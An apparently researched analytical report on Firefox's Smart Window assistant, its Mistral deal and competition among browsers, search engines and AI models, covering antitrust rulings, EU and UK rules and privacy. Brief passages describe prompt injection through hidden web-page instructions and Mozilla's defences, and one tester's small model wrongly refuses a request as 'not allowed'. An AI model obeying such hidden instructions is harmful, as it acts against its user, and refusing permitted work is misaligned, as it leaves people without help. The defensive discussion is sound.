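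ChatGPT's lead is also shrinking. According to Sensor Tower, its share fell from about half in January to 46.4% by the end of May, when Gemini had 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude, with 245 million users, had 10.3%. These percentages appear to be shares of the assistants' combined user counts, so someone who uses two assistants counts twice. The American Bazaar attributes Gemini's rise partly to its links with Google's other products, and Claude's to its reputation for productive work. Claude also had no widely used browser or operating system to distribute it.

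DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is a closer comparison for Mistral. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026. DeepSeek was still far behind the leaders, with less than 5% of users by the end of May, but it had built a considerable audience with openly available models and its own app. Mistral also has an app but hasn't matched that audience. Access to someone else's browser might help Mistral more than it would have helped DeepSeek, but it is equally possible that access was never the main obstacle.

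All these figures count people who use a product, while Mozilla's premise is about models, and a product can run on another company's model. Much of Copilot's use is also use of OpenAI's models, and 赵 notes that Google supplies the model underneath Apple Intelligence and Siri, Apple's AI features. An iPhone owner who asks Siri a question may therefore be using a Google model without having chosen Gemini or even heard of it. In such cases distribution almost entirely decides which model people use, and rankings of assistants don't show this.

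### How much model quality still matters

People would have a good reason to seek out a model that was far better than the others at everything they ask for. For routine work, such a lead has become less likely. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

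A task such as summarising a news article stays about as difficult as it was, while the cost of doing it well falls sharply. More suppliers can then afford to offer a model that is good enough, and a browser maker can afford to give it away. Falling prices alone don't prove that models have become interchangeable, though, since a single company could be responsible for every price cut.

A person with difficult work to do would be unwise to settle for whichever model their browser offers, because models can differ widely in how well they do it. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus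 5.5.

Several models can probably do most of a browser assistant's work, such as summarising pages and grouping tabs, about equally well. Mozilla uses one of Google's lighter models to fill in forms, which suggests that it doesn't think every job needs the best model available. Research across a dozen pages that contradict each other is harder, and a weaker model might miss something without the reader noticing.

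People may tolerate modest differences in quality even when they notice them. For some of the Google users trying Bing, Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page, so the most relevant links came last. These users rated Bing clearly lower than others in the trial did. Yet Bing's share was only 3.4 points lower among them, a difference that could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. If people respond so little to reversed search results, a slightly weaker summary is unlikely to make many of them look for the model menu.

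Mozilla's premise looks most plausible for the everyday tasks that a browser assistant handles, where several models are good enough and the browser's maker can favour one without users minding much. But users then also gain less from being able to choose a model, at least in the quality of the answers. They might still care which company receives their data, or how well a model writes French. If browser assistants take on longer jobs, such as planning and booking an entire trip, the gap between models could become large enough for ordinary users to notice, which would give them a better reason to switch from the default.

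## Who controls the browser, the search engine and the model

Mozilla warned of a handful of closed-model companies controlling every layer between a person and the web, but it didn't name any. Google is the obvious candidate, since it owns Chrome, Google Search and Gemini. Microsoft comes close because it owns Edge and Bing, though it built Copilot largely on models from OpenAI, in which it has invested heavily. Apple owns Safari but gets its default search engine and main AI model from Google. OpenAI and Anthropic make leading models, but OpenAI has discontinued its browser and Anthropic has never released one.

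Only one company, or perhaps two, owns a browser, a search engine and a model. But a company that owns all three can still let people use rival models, and a company can supply the search engine and model for a browser it doesn't own. Mozilla's warning depends on whether an owner can keep rivals from reaching users, a practice economists call foreclosure.

### How an owner could shut out rivals

Suppose someone has six flats for rent open in browser tabs and wants help choosing one. If the browser's maker also owns a model, it could keep other assistants out of the job in four steps:

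1. It puts a button for its own assistant in the toolbar. A rival has to persuade the person to open a website or install something.
2. It lets its own assistant read all six listings and find the one the person closed yesterday. A rival's website sees nothing until the person pastes the text in.
3. It refuses to give rivals the same access, or gives it on worse terms, with more warnings or slower responses.
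4. It uses the resulting questions and corrections to improve its assistant. The rival learns less and falls behind.

The fourth step makes foreclosure hard to prove, because by the time anyone investigates, the owner's assistant may be better and people may choose it for that reason.

The best-documented example is on phones. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, an official explanation of a July 2026 decision, lists 11 Android features that AI assistants rely on and says many of the key ones are almost exclusively available to Gemini. The economist Scott Morton (2026) gives examples in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*. Holding down the home button opens Google's tools, which can read what is on the screen. The chip that detects "Hey Google" doesn't respond to other companies' wake words. Only the default assistant can search the data that apps store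 centrally on the phone, and Android allows one default at a time. People can still install a rival as an ordinary app, but it can't do much of what makes an assistant useful.

Desktop Chrome is more open. Other companies can write extensions for it, and with the user's permission an extension can read pages, see open tabs and search the browsing history. Anthropic released one for Claude in 2025 that can also click and type on websites. An extension starts at a disadvantage because people have to find and approve it, but it can reach the same flat listings. But Google writes the rules for extensions and can change them. Its last major revision, Manifest V3, weakened many ad blockers, and Google defended it on grounds of security, privacy and performance.

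Apple's treatment of ChatGPT shows how a rival model can become less prominent without being removed. Siri used to suggest passing a question to ChatGPT when that seemed likely to help. In macOS 27, ChatGPT answers only when the user specifically asks for it, according to MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026). One innocent explanation is that the new Siri can answer more questions itself. Still, OpenAI lost a route to Mac users because Apple, which controls the operating system, improved its own product.

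The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. In the American search case, the court found that Google's deals had deprived rivals of the queries they needed to improve, and Scott Morton thinks the same could happen in AI. But Anthropic makes some of the strongest models without having a browser or a search engine. A company can evidently build a very good model without that data, though it might still struggle to learn how people use an assistant across their tabs.

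Google also has a motive that Mozilla didn't mention. Much of its income comes from advertising on search pages, and each question that another company's assistant answers could mean one fewer search. Google's main reason for restraint is that people might switch browsers if it blocked an assistant they liked.

### The case for integration

A browser with one assistant is simpler because it has one account, one set of privacy settings and no menu of unfamiliar model names. Many people would gain little from having to choose a model for routine jobs such as page summaries.

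Integration can also cost less. A browser maker that uses an outside model normally has to cover the supplier's computing costs and profit margin, whereas Google can use its own model at cost. Google can also design the model and the device together. Scott Morton notes that an assistant built to run on the phone will perform badly on cheap hardware, while one that runs in the cloud wastes an expensive chip. She expects users to learn which combinations work, but an integrated company can match the assistant to the device for them.

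Security is the most serious argument against giving more companies' assistants access to the browser. A web page can contain hidden instructions that trick an assistant into acting against its user, and the damage is greater if the assistant can read email or place orders. Every additional company with that access could make a mistake or let an attacker in. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* that Google made a similar argument against the EU's plans, warning that deep permissions for outside apps would bypass safety protections.

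Google obviously benefits from this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. Scott Morton rejects Apple's similar claim about privacy because users are asking for assistants that read their messages, Apple has already let Google's model in, and Apple could set standards for others. The point about Google is less persuasive than the other two because Apple negotiated with one large partner, which is easier to supervise than every company that passes a test.

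Firefox has a similar trade-off, since Mozilla's server shields users from the model company but means that another company also handles their questions.

### Browsers and their assistants in late 2026

The latest browser shares come from two trackers that measure different things. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large part of the web's traffic, counts requests from people's browsers. From July to September 2026, Chrome accounted for 68.60% of those requests and Safari for 17.77%, according to TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026*. Chrome's share was almost the same on phones and desktop computers.

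StatCounter measures usage across a large network of websites. Expanded Ramblings' *Internet Browser Statistics, History and Facts 2026* gives its January figure for Opera as 1.95%, and a later page on the same site puts Edge at 5.46% in February. These figures don't show how many people use each browser or how many of them use an assistant. Brave and Perplexity's Comet share Chrome's underlying code and tend to identify themselves to websites as Chrome, so their usage is mostly counted as Chrome's.

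The table includes OpenAI's discontinued browser for comparison. The details of models and substitution for Edge, Comet, Brave and Opera describe what the companies offered in 2025, and some will have changed.

| Browser and owner | Share of web use | Usual default search engine | Built-in assistant | Model behind it | Can users substitute another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Google) | 68.6%, Cloudflare | Google | Gemini in Chrome | Google's Gemini | Not inside the assistant; extensions can add others |
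| Safari (Apple) | 17.8%, Cloudflare | Google | Siri AI | An Apple model based on Gemini | ChatGPT, on request |
| Edge (Microsoft) | 5.5%, StatCounter | Bing | Copilot | Largely OpenAI's | Not inside the assistant; extensions can add others |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI), discontinued | No separate figure | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | OpenAI's | Only among OpenAI's models |
| Comet (Perplexity) | No separate figure | Perplexity | Comet Assistant | Perplexity's own and other companies' | Yes, for paying subscribers |
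| Brave (Brave Software) | No separate figure | Brave Search | Leo | Several, including open-weight models and Claude | Yes, from a menu or by connecting their own |
| Opera (Opera, majority-owned by the Chinese company Kunlun) | About 2%, StatCounter | Google | Opera AI, formerly Aria | OpenAI's and Google's | In some versions |

Mozilla's best evidence is in the first two rows. Chrome and Safari together handle about 86% of the web traffic Cloudflare attributes to people. In both, Google supplies the default search engine and the model behind the main assistant. Mozilla's warning about companies that own every layer doesn't quite fit Safari, because Google reaches Safari's users through contracts with Apple.

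That figure greatly overstates how many people use Google's models in a browser. Many people never open an assistant, and Apple has held back the new Siri from iPhones and iPads in the EU, blaming EU rules. Apple also says it discards the personal data used to answer a question. If so, Google may gain money and influence from the arrangement without getting the data needed for the fourth step.

The lower rows give Mozilla's argument less support. Brave, Comet and some versions of Opera already let people choose between companies' models, and Brave, like Firefox, lets them connect their own. Varma's claim that rival browsers allow only their own company's AI is therefore wrong even for built-in assistants. Brave, also an independent browser, carried a Mistral model before Firefox did. It made Mixtral the default in Leo in January 2024, more than two and a half years before Mozilla's announcement.

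Perplexity and Brave each own a browser and a search service, yet both offer other companies' models, so common ownership doesn't have to close a browser to outside models. But the browsers with the widest choice have few users, while the most popular one has a single supplier for its assistant. Brave's menu of models doesn't help people who never consider changing browser.

Safari could become more open. In June, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that people would be able to choose any AI provider that supported a new Apple feature called Extensions. In September, a developer found hidden code that would let Claude appear in Siri much as ChatGPT does, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). The code could also let an app replace the model that Siri uses on Apple's servers,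 but *Siri-Unterbau* (Nicolas, 2026) pointed out that Apple had not opened these options to the public. 9to5Mac tried ChatGPT in a beta of the Siri app and found no way to make ChatGPT the permanent default. Closing and reopening the app brought back Siri, possibly because of a bug.

Apple has been adding AI to Safari. *Here's everything new coming to Safari on macOS 27 Golden Gate* (Mendes, 2026) lists tab organisation and alerts about changes to websites, both close to features in Smart Window. A test version of macOS 27.3 brought Siri AI actions to Safari in November, according to MobileSyrup's *Safari gets Siri AI actions and Vertical Tabs with macOS 27.3* (2026). As Safari's built-in tools improve, Apple's decision about outside models will matter more.

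### The American case against Google

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. The ruling centred on payments and contracts that made Google the default search engine. Google paid Apple about 36% of search revenue for default placement in Safari and elsewhere on Apple's devices.

Mehta announced remedies in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, but he banned exclusive distribution deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini in return for the Play Store, its Android app shop, and it may not stop them from also offering a rival assistant. It must share some search data with competitors. Google may still pay for placement, including Gemini's, although a December 2025 order limited default deals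 to one year. One of Mehta's concerns was that banning payments would hurt the companies that receive them, including Mozilla.

These remedies help companies that want to put rival assistants on Samsung phones. They do much less about Chrome, because Google doesn't need a contract to put Gemini in its own browser. A ban on exclusive distribution of the Gemini app also might not cover Apple's use of a Gemini model inside Siri.

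Scott Morton wants the European Commission to investigate Apple's deal to use Google's Gemini model separately. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini, while Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year in search revenue. She points out that Google could raise the search payment to cancel out what Apple pays for Gemini. The public knows too little about the contract to tell whether it restricts other AI companies.

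Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse the decision to let Google keep sharing search advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that sued with it want a ban on payments for default placement on phones. Without one, they argued, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

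In an October filing, Google asked the appeals court to throw out the monopoly ruling, arguing that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Google and the Justice Department jointly requested a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They were also disputing in the lower court how to carry out the existing order, and Google accused the government of demanding measures that Mehta had never intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

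Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the remedies are too weak for the offences. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. In a case about advertising technology, another judge also declined to break Google up, in an order made public the day Mozilla announced the Mistral deal. Vaheesan accepts that Google first won the search market with a better product. The same could happen in AI if Gemini gains users on merit and Google later uses its other products to protect that lead.

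### The EU's rules for Android and AI

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach people, without requiring regulators to prove a monopoly first. One duty is interoperability, which means a gatekeeper must give rivals free access to the operating system features that its own services use.

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission set out what this means for AI assistants on Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have. Google must let rival assistants respond to the home button or their own wake word, use information from other apps and carry out tasks in them, all with the user's consent. It must make most of the changes by 1 August 2027, but has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

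The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) covers a second decision, on search data. From January 2027, Google must start sharing anonymised data with eligible search providers, including AI chatbots that can search the web. This could weaken the fourth step in the foreclosure sequence, because rivals could learn from searches made on Google.

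Both decisions are binding, but they specify Google's duties without ruling on whether it broke the law. A week later, the Commission did find violations, and its €890 million fine included €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). This is evidence of Google using one layer to help another, although it concerned search rankings and not the placement of Gemini.

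The Android decision is weaker than the Commission's draft in some ways. The draft had set January 2027 as the deadline for many of the changes. For five sensitive features, Google may also require rivals to meet privacy and security standards, with independent bodies helping to certify them. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate* argues that this returns some of the control the draft would have taken from Google. The requirement is also a reasonable answer to Google's security objection, provided the standards don't become another way to keep rivals out. Google has to publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, which will give a better idea of how open the system will be.

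Mistral could gain more from this decision than from Firefox. Its assistant could become available from the home button on most European phones, while Firefox's Smart Window is an optional desktop feature. But the EU has so far done little about browser assistants. The interoperability duty applies to operating systems and virtual assistants, so the decision doesn't require Google to give rivals the same access to tabs in desktop Chrome that Gemini has.

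### The UK's proposed choice screen

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has concentrated on search. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status", which allows the CMA to set rules for the company. In June 2026 it required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search, to rank results fairly and to let people transfer their data.

In September, the CMA (2026) went further, proposing that Google show people a choice of search services when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and again every year. AI assistants such as ChatGPT could appear on the list if they met technical and security requirements. The screen would have 12 slots, and people using Chrome on desktop computers or Apple's mobile devices couldn't skip it (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*).

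The plan also includes a test-drive of at least a week, which may matter more than the number of slots, given the results of the paid Bing trial.

The proposal would let an AI company compete for searches typed into Chrome, but it covers only the choice of search service. Someone who picked ChatGPT would presumably still find Gemini in Chrome's sidebar, with the same access to tabs.

The consultation closed on 9 October, and the CMA published the responses on its *Google's general search services* (2026) page on 26 October. Wraight (2026) reported in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* that the regulator was still analysing them on 5 November. It expected to decide by the end of the year.

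### How far concentration has gone

Concentration across the layers is established in Google's case. Google owns the most popular browser, a search engine, and one of the leading families of models. A court has ruled that it illegally maintained a monopoly in search, though the ruling is subject to appeal. On Android, Google has also kept key features from rival assistants.

In desktop browsers, where Smart Window competes, foreclosure has at most begun. Gemini has the best position in Chrome, but other assistants can still reach users through extensions. If Google restricted what those extensions could read, or kept Chrome's most useful functions for Gemini, Mozilla's warning would become much more convincing.

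A handful of closed-model companies could come to control the browser, the search engine and the model, but this has not happened yet. Microsoft has all three but only a small share of the browser market, and OpenAI has left that market. The evidence points to a narrower danger than the one Mozilla described, that of a single company supplying the search engine and the model for both its own browser and its largest competitor's.

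## How choosing a model works in Firefox, and what Mistral adds

Mozilla has responded to browsers with a single built-in model by letting Firefox users turn AI off, pick a model from a list, or connect any model they like. But connecting an outside model takes much more effort than turning AI off, and Mozilla keeps a good deal of control over how the listed models behave.

### Setting up the assistant

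Beta users on a desktop computer select Smart Window from Firefox's main menu. They can open a new window or convert their current one, which keeps its tabs. They then sign in to a Mozilla account and accept Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of Use* (2026), which restrict the feature to adults.

Firefox also asks people who opt in to Smart Window to pick a model and choose what the assistant may learn from. When It's FOSS, a Linux news site, tried the beta, Firefox had already ticked the options for chats and browsing activity, so people who don't want personalisation have to opt out.

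To change the model later, people open Firefox's settings, then AI Controls, then the Smart Window settings, and pick another under "Assistant model". They can do this as often as they like. Switching between the chatbots in Firefox's ordinary sidebar is more convenient because the control is in the sidebar itself. Mistral's chatbot, which Mozilla lists as Le Chat, was already available there before the September deal. The deal added Mistral to the assistant that can read people's tabs.

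The compulsory account has put some people off. In *Smart Window Beta Feedback*, a thread that Mozilla employee laustin opened on the company's forum, one user stopped at the sign-in screen and asked why anyone running a model on their own computer should need an account. Mozilla's staff replied that accounts reduce fraud and let them control costs by enforcing daily usage limits. Neither reason applies very well to a model that costs Mozilla nothing to run. The staff said they hoped to drop the requirement in a future release.

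### Turning AI off

Turning AI off is much simpler. Firefox 148 introduced AI Controls, a settings page with a switch at the top that blocks all the browser's current and future AI features and stops Firefox from advertising them. People who object only to Smart Window can block it separately.

The decision is easy to reverse, even for a single feature. In his March interview with Mozilla, Varma gave the example of someone who blocks everything and then turns translation back on for a trip abroad.

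Mozilla still decides what the switch covers. Varma said AI has no single definition, so his team talked to users and looked at the technology behind each feature before drawing up a list. The list includes translation, automatic descriptions of images in PDFs, and suggestions for grouping tabs. The controls cover less on phones, which have fewer AI features. On Android they cover page summaries, translation and voice search, according to eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps*.

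Turning off the assistant is probably the strongest choice Firefox offers, because it takes no technical knowledge and lasts through later updates. But it doesn't increase competition between models, since someone who turns the assistant off isn't using Mistral either.

### Choosing by label

The beta began with three models, labeled by purpose: "Fast" (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), "Flexible" (Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba), and "Personalized" (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B). Mozilla suggested Fast for short answers and Personalized for people who wanted the assistant to use their memories more often. In the spring, it told anyone without a preference to pick Flexible.

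Mozilla's engineers test models on the jobs people do in a browser, such as summarising a page, answering questions about it and comparing products. They also enter prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and count how often each model refuses, as Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private* explains. Mozilla considers cost too, because it pays for the chats. Finally, the engineers compare the candidates to choose a label for each. They labelled Gemini "Fast" because it gave shorter answers more quickly.

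Labels help people who have never heard of gpt-oss-120B, probably most people, but they can also hide the supplier. In the early version that OMG! Ubuntu (2026) tried, the models' names appeared only in the settings, not on the selection screen. Mozilla's developers later added the maker's name to the setup screen. Even so, the reviewer at It's FOSS picked the personalised option without noticing that the model came from OpenAI, and then went into the settings to change it. A tester in laustin's thread compared the descriptions to a children's menu that lists a "Galaxy Smoothie" instead of the ingredients.

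The model labels matter for Mozilla's claim that AI providers can compete in the browser. A person who picks "Fast" may not know or care that Google supplies it. The supplier's model gets used, but the supplier is unlikely to gain a reputation that leads the person to seek out its other products. Mistral wants to become better known among consumers, so it needs them to notice its name as well as its model's label.

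Mozilla can also change which model a label refers to. A ticket in its public list of development tasks, *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article*, describes an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, planned for Firefox 152. Someone who picked Fast in April had, in effect, let Mozilla choose their model from then on, though most people would presumably welcome the newer version.

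### What Mistral replaced

Accounts of how the menu changed in September differ slightly. In *Firefox lance son assistant IA en français, une première en Europe*, Belfiore (2026) described Mistral Small 4 as the recommended option in the United States and Canada. Rudra reported that it had replaced OpenAI's model in the Personalized category, but that the other models were still available.

Rudra's two statements are compatible if "the other models" means Google's and Alibaba's, and the number of models Mozilla offered supports him. Mozilla offered three before the deal, and in November the Smart Window product page, *Built for getting stuff done*, still offered three, besides letting people connect their own. If Mozilla added one, it must have removed another.

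So OpenAI's model has very probably gone, although Mozilla's announcement didn't mention this or explain what happened to people who had chosen it. The deal therefore replaced one of the three suppliers in the beta instead of adding a fourth, which is a smaller gain in competition than the announcement implied.

Mozilla added Mistral Small 4 in the United States and Canada, most likely in place of gpt-oss-120B. Belfiore reports that Mozilla recommends the model there, which is plausible given Mozilla's remark about recommending Mistral, but the announcement describes it only as "a new AI model" for those two countries. The model is also available in France, but there is no comparable report that Mozilla recommends it there. Mistral isn't the default for chat in any of the three countries, since new users have to pick a model themselves. Mistral's claim to power Smart Window is accurate only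 for people who picked its model.

French users may have had Mistral earlier than the announcement suggests. Mozilla's *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article for Fx155* is a request to add Mistral to the help page in time for Firefox 155, due on 1 September. A volunteer had finished the French translation by 10 August. If Mistral arrived with Firefox 155, the French beta had a European model from its first day, two weeks before the companies announced it.

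### Connecting any other model

People who don't like Mozilla's list can connect a model of their own, either through an online service or on their own computer. Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* gives instructions for both. Using OpenRouter, for example, works like this:

1. The person opens an OpenRouter account and creates a key, a kind of password for software.
2. They find a model on OpenRouter's list and copy its identifier.
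3. In the Smart Window settings, they select the custom option and paste in the identifier, OpenRouter's web address and the key.
4. Firefox now sends their questions to OpenRouter, without going through Mozilla's server.

Users who want to keep everything on their own computer can instead install a program such as Ollama or Lemonade Server, download a model and give Firefox the program's local address.

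This makes Firefox unusually open for anyone who can follow these steps. It also meant that skilled users didn't have to wait for the September deal, which mostly saved them some pasting. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, was sending requests to the model through Mistral's own service on the day it came out in March.

Mozilla warns, however, that Smart Window may not work properly with a custom model. Its examples of local models have 3 or 4 billion parameters, because an ordinary computer can't run much more. One tester in laustin's thread connected a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which refused a request because the web address was "not allowed". Mozilla's instructions for Lemonade set the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once, to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). That is roughly 6,000 English words, so three long product reviews might not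 fit.

At first Mozilla didn't offer the custom option during setup, so people had to start with a cloud model and change it afterwards. Its staff admitted they had expected much less interest in custom models and promised to improve setup. But most people will never create a software key, so they can choose only from the models on Mozilla's menu.

### What Mozilla still decides

When a user picks a model, Mozilla still makes several other decisions, including what goes in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with each question. Mozilla publishes these instructions in a catalogue called *AI Window Prompts*. It writes separate versions for different models and for different jobs, such as chatting, naming a conversation or creating memories, and Firefox selects the right one.

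In its instructions for Qwen's chats, Mozilla tells the model that it is "Smart Window", an assistant built into Firefox, and that it should help by summarising and comparing pages. This is one reason people may not notice a change of model. It also complicates comparisons between models, because someone may prefer Mistral's answers to Qwen's because of the instructions Mozilla wrote for Mistral. Mozilla can hardly avoid this, since models respond differently to the same instructions. Publishing the instructions at least lets outsiders check whether Mozilla has favoured one supplier.

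Mozilla also chose Exa as the assistant's search supplier and offers no menu of alternatives. *Firefox and Exa* (2026), which Mozilla published a month before the Mistral deal, justifies the partnership with much the same argument against one company owning the browser, the search engine and the model. Exa's chief executive, Will Bryk, called Firefox one of the last browsers not trying to own all three.

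The Exa deal avoids common ownership, but it doesn't meet the test of meaningful choice in Mozilla's September announcement, which was whether people could switch between providers. They can't switch the assistant's search provider. This may not matter much, because few people have an opinion about search indexes, and ordinary searches still go to whichever search engine the person has set. But a rival to Exa has to persuade Mozilla, while a rival to Mistral can at least reach people through the custom option.

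Mozilla promises "no defaults you didn't choose" on the product page. That claim is fair for chat, where people pick a model, but too broad for Smart Window as a whole. Exa is a default that users didn't choose, and Mozilla picked the models for the form filler and page watcher.

Mozilla has a good security reason to keep some of this control. To reduce the risk from instructions hidden in web pages, it shortens the page titles sent to the model and marks web content as untrusted. Firefox can also restrict what the assistant may do once a conversation contains such content. Mozilla can manage to test these protections with three models, but no company could test them with every model on OpenRouter.

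### Where the data goes

If the person comparing headphones has picked Mistral, Mozilla and its partners process a lot of information to answer the question, though they promise to keep very little of it. The table combines the accounts in Mozilla's privacy notice, its help pages and laustin's thread.

| Where | What arrives there | What stays there |
|---|---|---|
| The person's computer | Everything | Chats and memories, until the person deletes them or the memories expire |
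| Mozilla's server | The question, text from the pages, relevant memories; browsing activity used to create new memories | A usage count tied to a scrambled account number; some technical and interaction data; no chat text without permission |
| The company running the model | The same prompt, arriving from Mozilla's address | Nothing after the response |
| Exa | A search query without personal identifiers, when the model needs one | Nothing, under the commitment Mozilla announced with the partnership |

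Some questions need more data than this. If the person asks about headphones they looked at last week, Firefox may search the page titles and addresses in their browsing history and open the matching pages in the background. If the answer depends on where the person is, Firefox can use their approximate location. According to Mozilla's source code, it estimates the location from the internet connection and reduces it to city, region and country.

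Memories can draw on browsing in classic Firefox windows as well as Smart Window, but never on private windows. Firefox stores the finished memories on the person's computer, but by default it sends the underlying activity to Mozilla's server to create them. Mozilla says it keeps none of that activity, and people can turn memories off.

Mistral is covered by a promise of *zero data retention*, under which a supplier agrees not to keep the prompt or the answer once it has finished responding. The supplier still has to process the text in readable form. The promise is contractual, and users have no practical way to check it. It also doesn't make the text anonymous. Mozilla's server hides the user's internet address, but if the page on screen is an email with the user's name at the top, the prompt may well include that name.

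These are still strong terms for a free assistant, particularly for people who would otherwise use a chatbot that saves their conversations. But they are no reason to prefer Mistral, because Mozilla's rules give people the same formal protection with every model on the menu, including Google's. The privacy that Mistral advertises comes from Mozilla's arrangements with its suppliers. If someone connects a custom service, that service's terms apply instead.

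### Mistral Small 4 beside the other models

Mistral Small 4 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means its parameters are divided into groups, called experts, and it uses only some of them at a time. It has 128 experts and uses four for each token. Only 6.5 billion of its 119 billion parameters are active at once, according to Mistral's technical description. This makes the model fast and inexpensive to run for its size, though all 119 billion parameters still have to fit in memory. Qwen and gpt-oss work similarly.

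| Model | Label | Licence | Parameters | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (Google) | Fast | Closed | Google doesn't publish the number | Multilingual |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | Flexible | Apache 2.0 | 235 billion, 22 billion active | 119 languages and dialects, by Alibaba's count |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI), probably removed | Personalized | Apache 2.0 | 117 billion, about 5 billion active | Trained mostly on English |
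| Mistral Small 4 | Personalized | Apache 2.0 | 119 billion, 6.5 billion active | Dozens, including French, German and Arabic |

Mistral's model is nearly the same size as the OpenAI model it seems to have replaced and has the same licence. The clearest difference is language, since OpenAI trained gpt-oss mostly on English text. That would be a good reason to replace it before launching in France. But Alibaba says Qwen, another model on the menu, supports more languages than Mistral's.

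Mozilla gave no scores for its claim about multilingual performance and didn't link to an evaluation, so readers can't tell whether Mistral's French is better than Qwen's, or by how much. A useful test would give both models the same French pages and questions, and ask French speakers to rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Mozilla may well have run a test like this. It explained an earlier choice of Mistral more openly. Mozilla's *Under the hood* credits the older Mistral-Small model with speed, low cost, open weights and high-quality summaries. Mozilla used that model for Shake to Summarize, a phone feature released in September 2025, a year before the partnership.

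Mistral Small 4 scored low in independent testing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 20 on its general measure of AI ability, compared with 30 for Mistral's Medium 3.5, according to Beam's *Mistral AI*, a guide for businesses. Beam concludes that Mistral's models don't compete with the leaders on broad benchmarks, but recommends Small 4 for fast, cheap and private tasks. The score doesn't show how Small 4 compares with Gemini, Qwen or gpt-oss, which would require results for all of them from the same version of the test. It also measures general ability, which is only loosely related to a task like summarising a page about headphones.

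Small 4 can answer at once or reason through a problem step by step, which takes longer and usually suits harder questions. Neither company says in its announcement which setting Smart Window uses, though the setting could affect the quality of the answers as much as the choice of model does.

Mistral also makes stronger models, such as Mistral Large 4, which its *Models Overview* lists first. Google, too, makes stronger models than its Flash Lite models, which are among its lightest. Mozilla pays for people's chats, so its menu offers inexpensive models that are good enough for browsing, and suppliers compete for a place there on cost as much as on quality. Someone who wants a company's best model has to connect it themselves and usually pay for it.

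### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model makes its users less dependent on the company that trained it. If Google raised the price of Gemini or withdrew a version, Mozilla would have to accept the change or move people to a different model. Mozilla could respond to the same change from Mistral without switching people to a different model, by running Mistral Small 4 on its own servers or hiring another company to run it. The model's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification, and Mistral can't revoke it for copies people already have.

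Mozilla already does this on phones. Firefox's page summaries use Apple's technology on some newer iPhones, but eWeek reports that on other supported devices they come from Mozilla's own service, which runs a version of Mistral Small.

But the files for Small 4 come to 242 gigabytes, as Willison noted, and Mistral's minimum requirements start with data-centre hardware such as an Nvidia DGX B200. The freedom to move therefore belongs mainly to organisations like Mozilla, and ordinary users benefit only if Mozilla uses it on their behalf. It also applies only to models Mistral has already released. If Mistral kept its next model closed, Mozilla could keep running Small 4 but would gradually fall behind.

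People disagree about whether such a model is "open source". With ordinary software, the source is the code that programmers write, and anyone who has it can rebuild the program. Mistral's weights alone aren't enough to rebuild the model or examine the data it was trained on. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore asks AI developers for the training code and detailed information about the data.

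People who accept the looser use of "open source" point out that Apache 2.0 is an open-source licence, and that developers who want to adapt a model nearly always start from the weights. The weights and the licence let Mozilla change suppliers, which is the benefit that matters most in its argument about competition. But a researcher who wants to know why the model treats a topic as it does needs more than these, so "open weight" is the more accurate term for Mistral Small 4.

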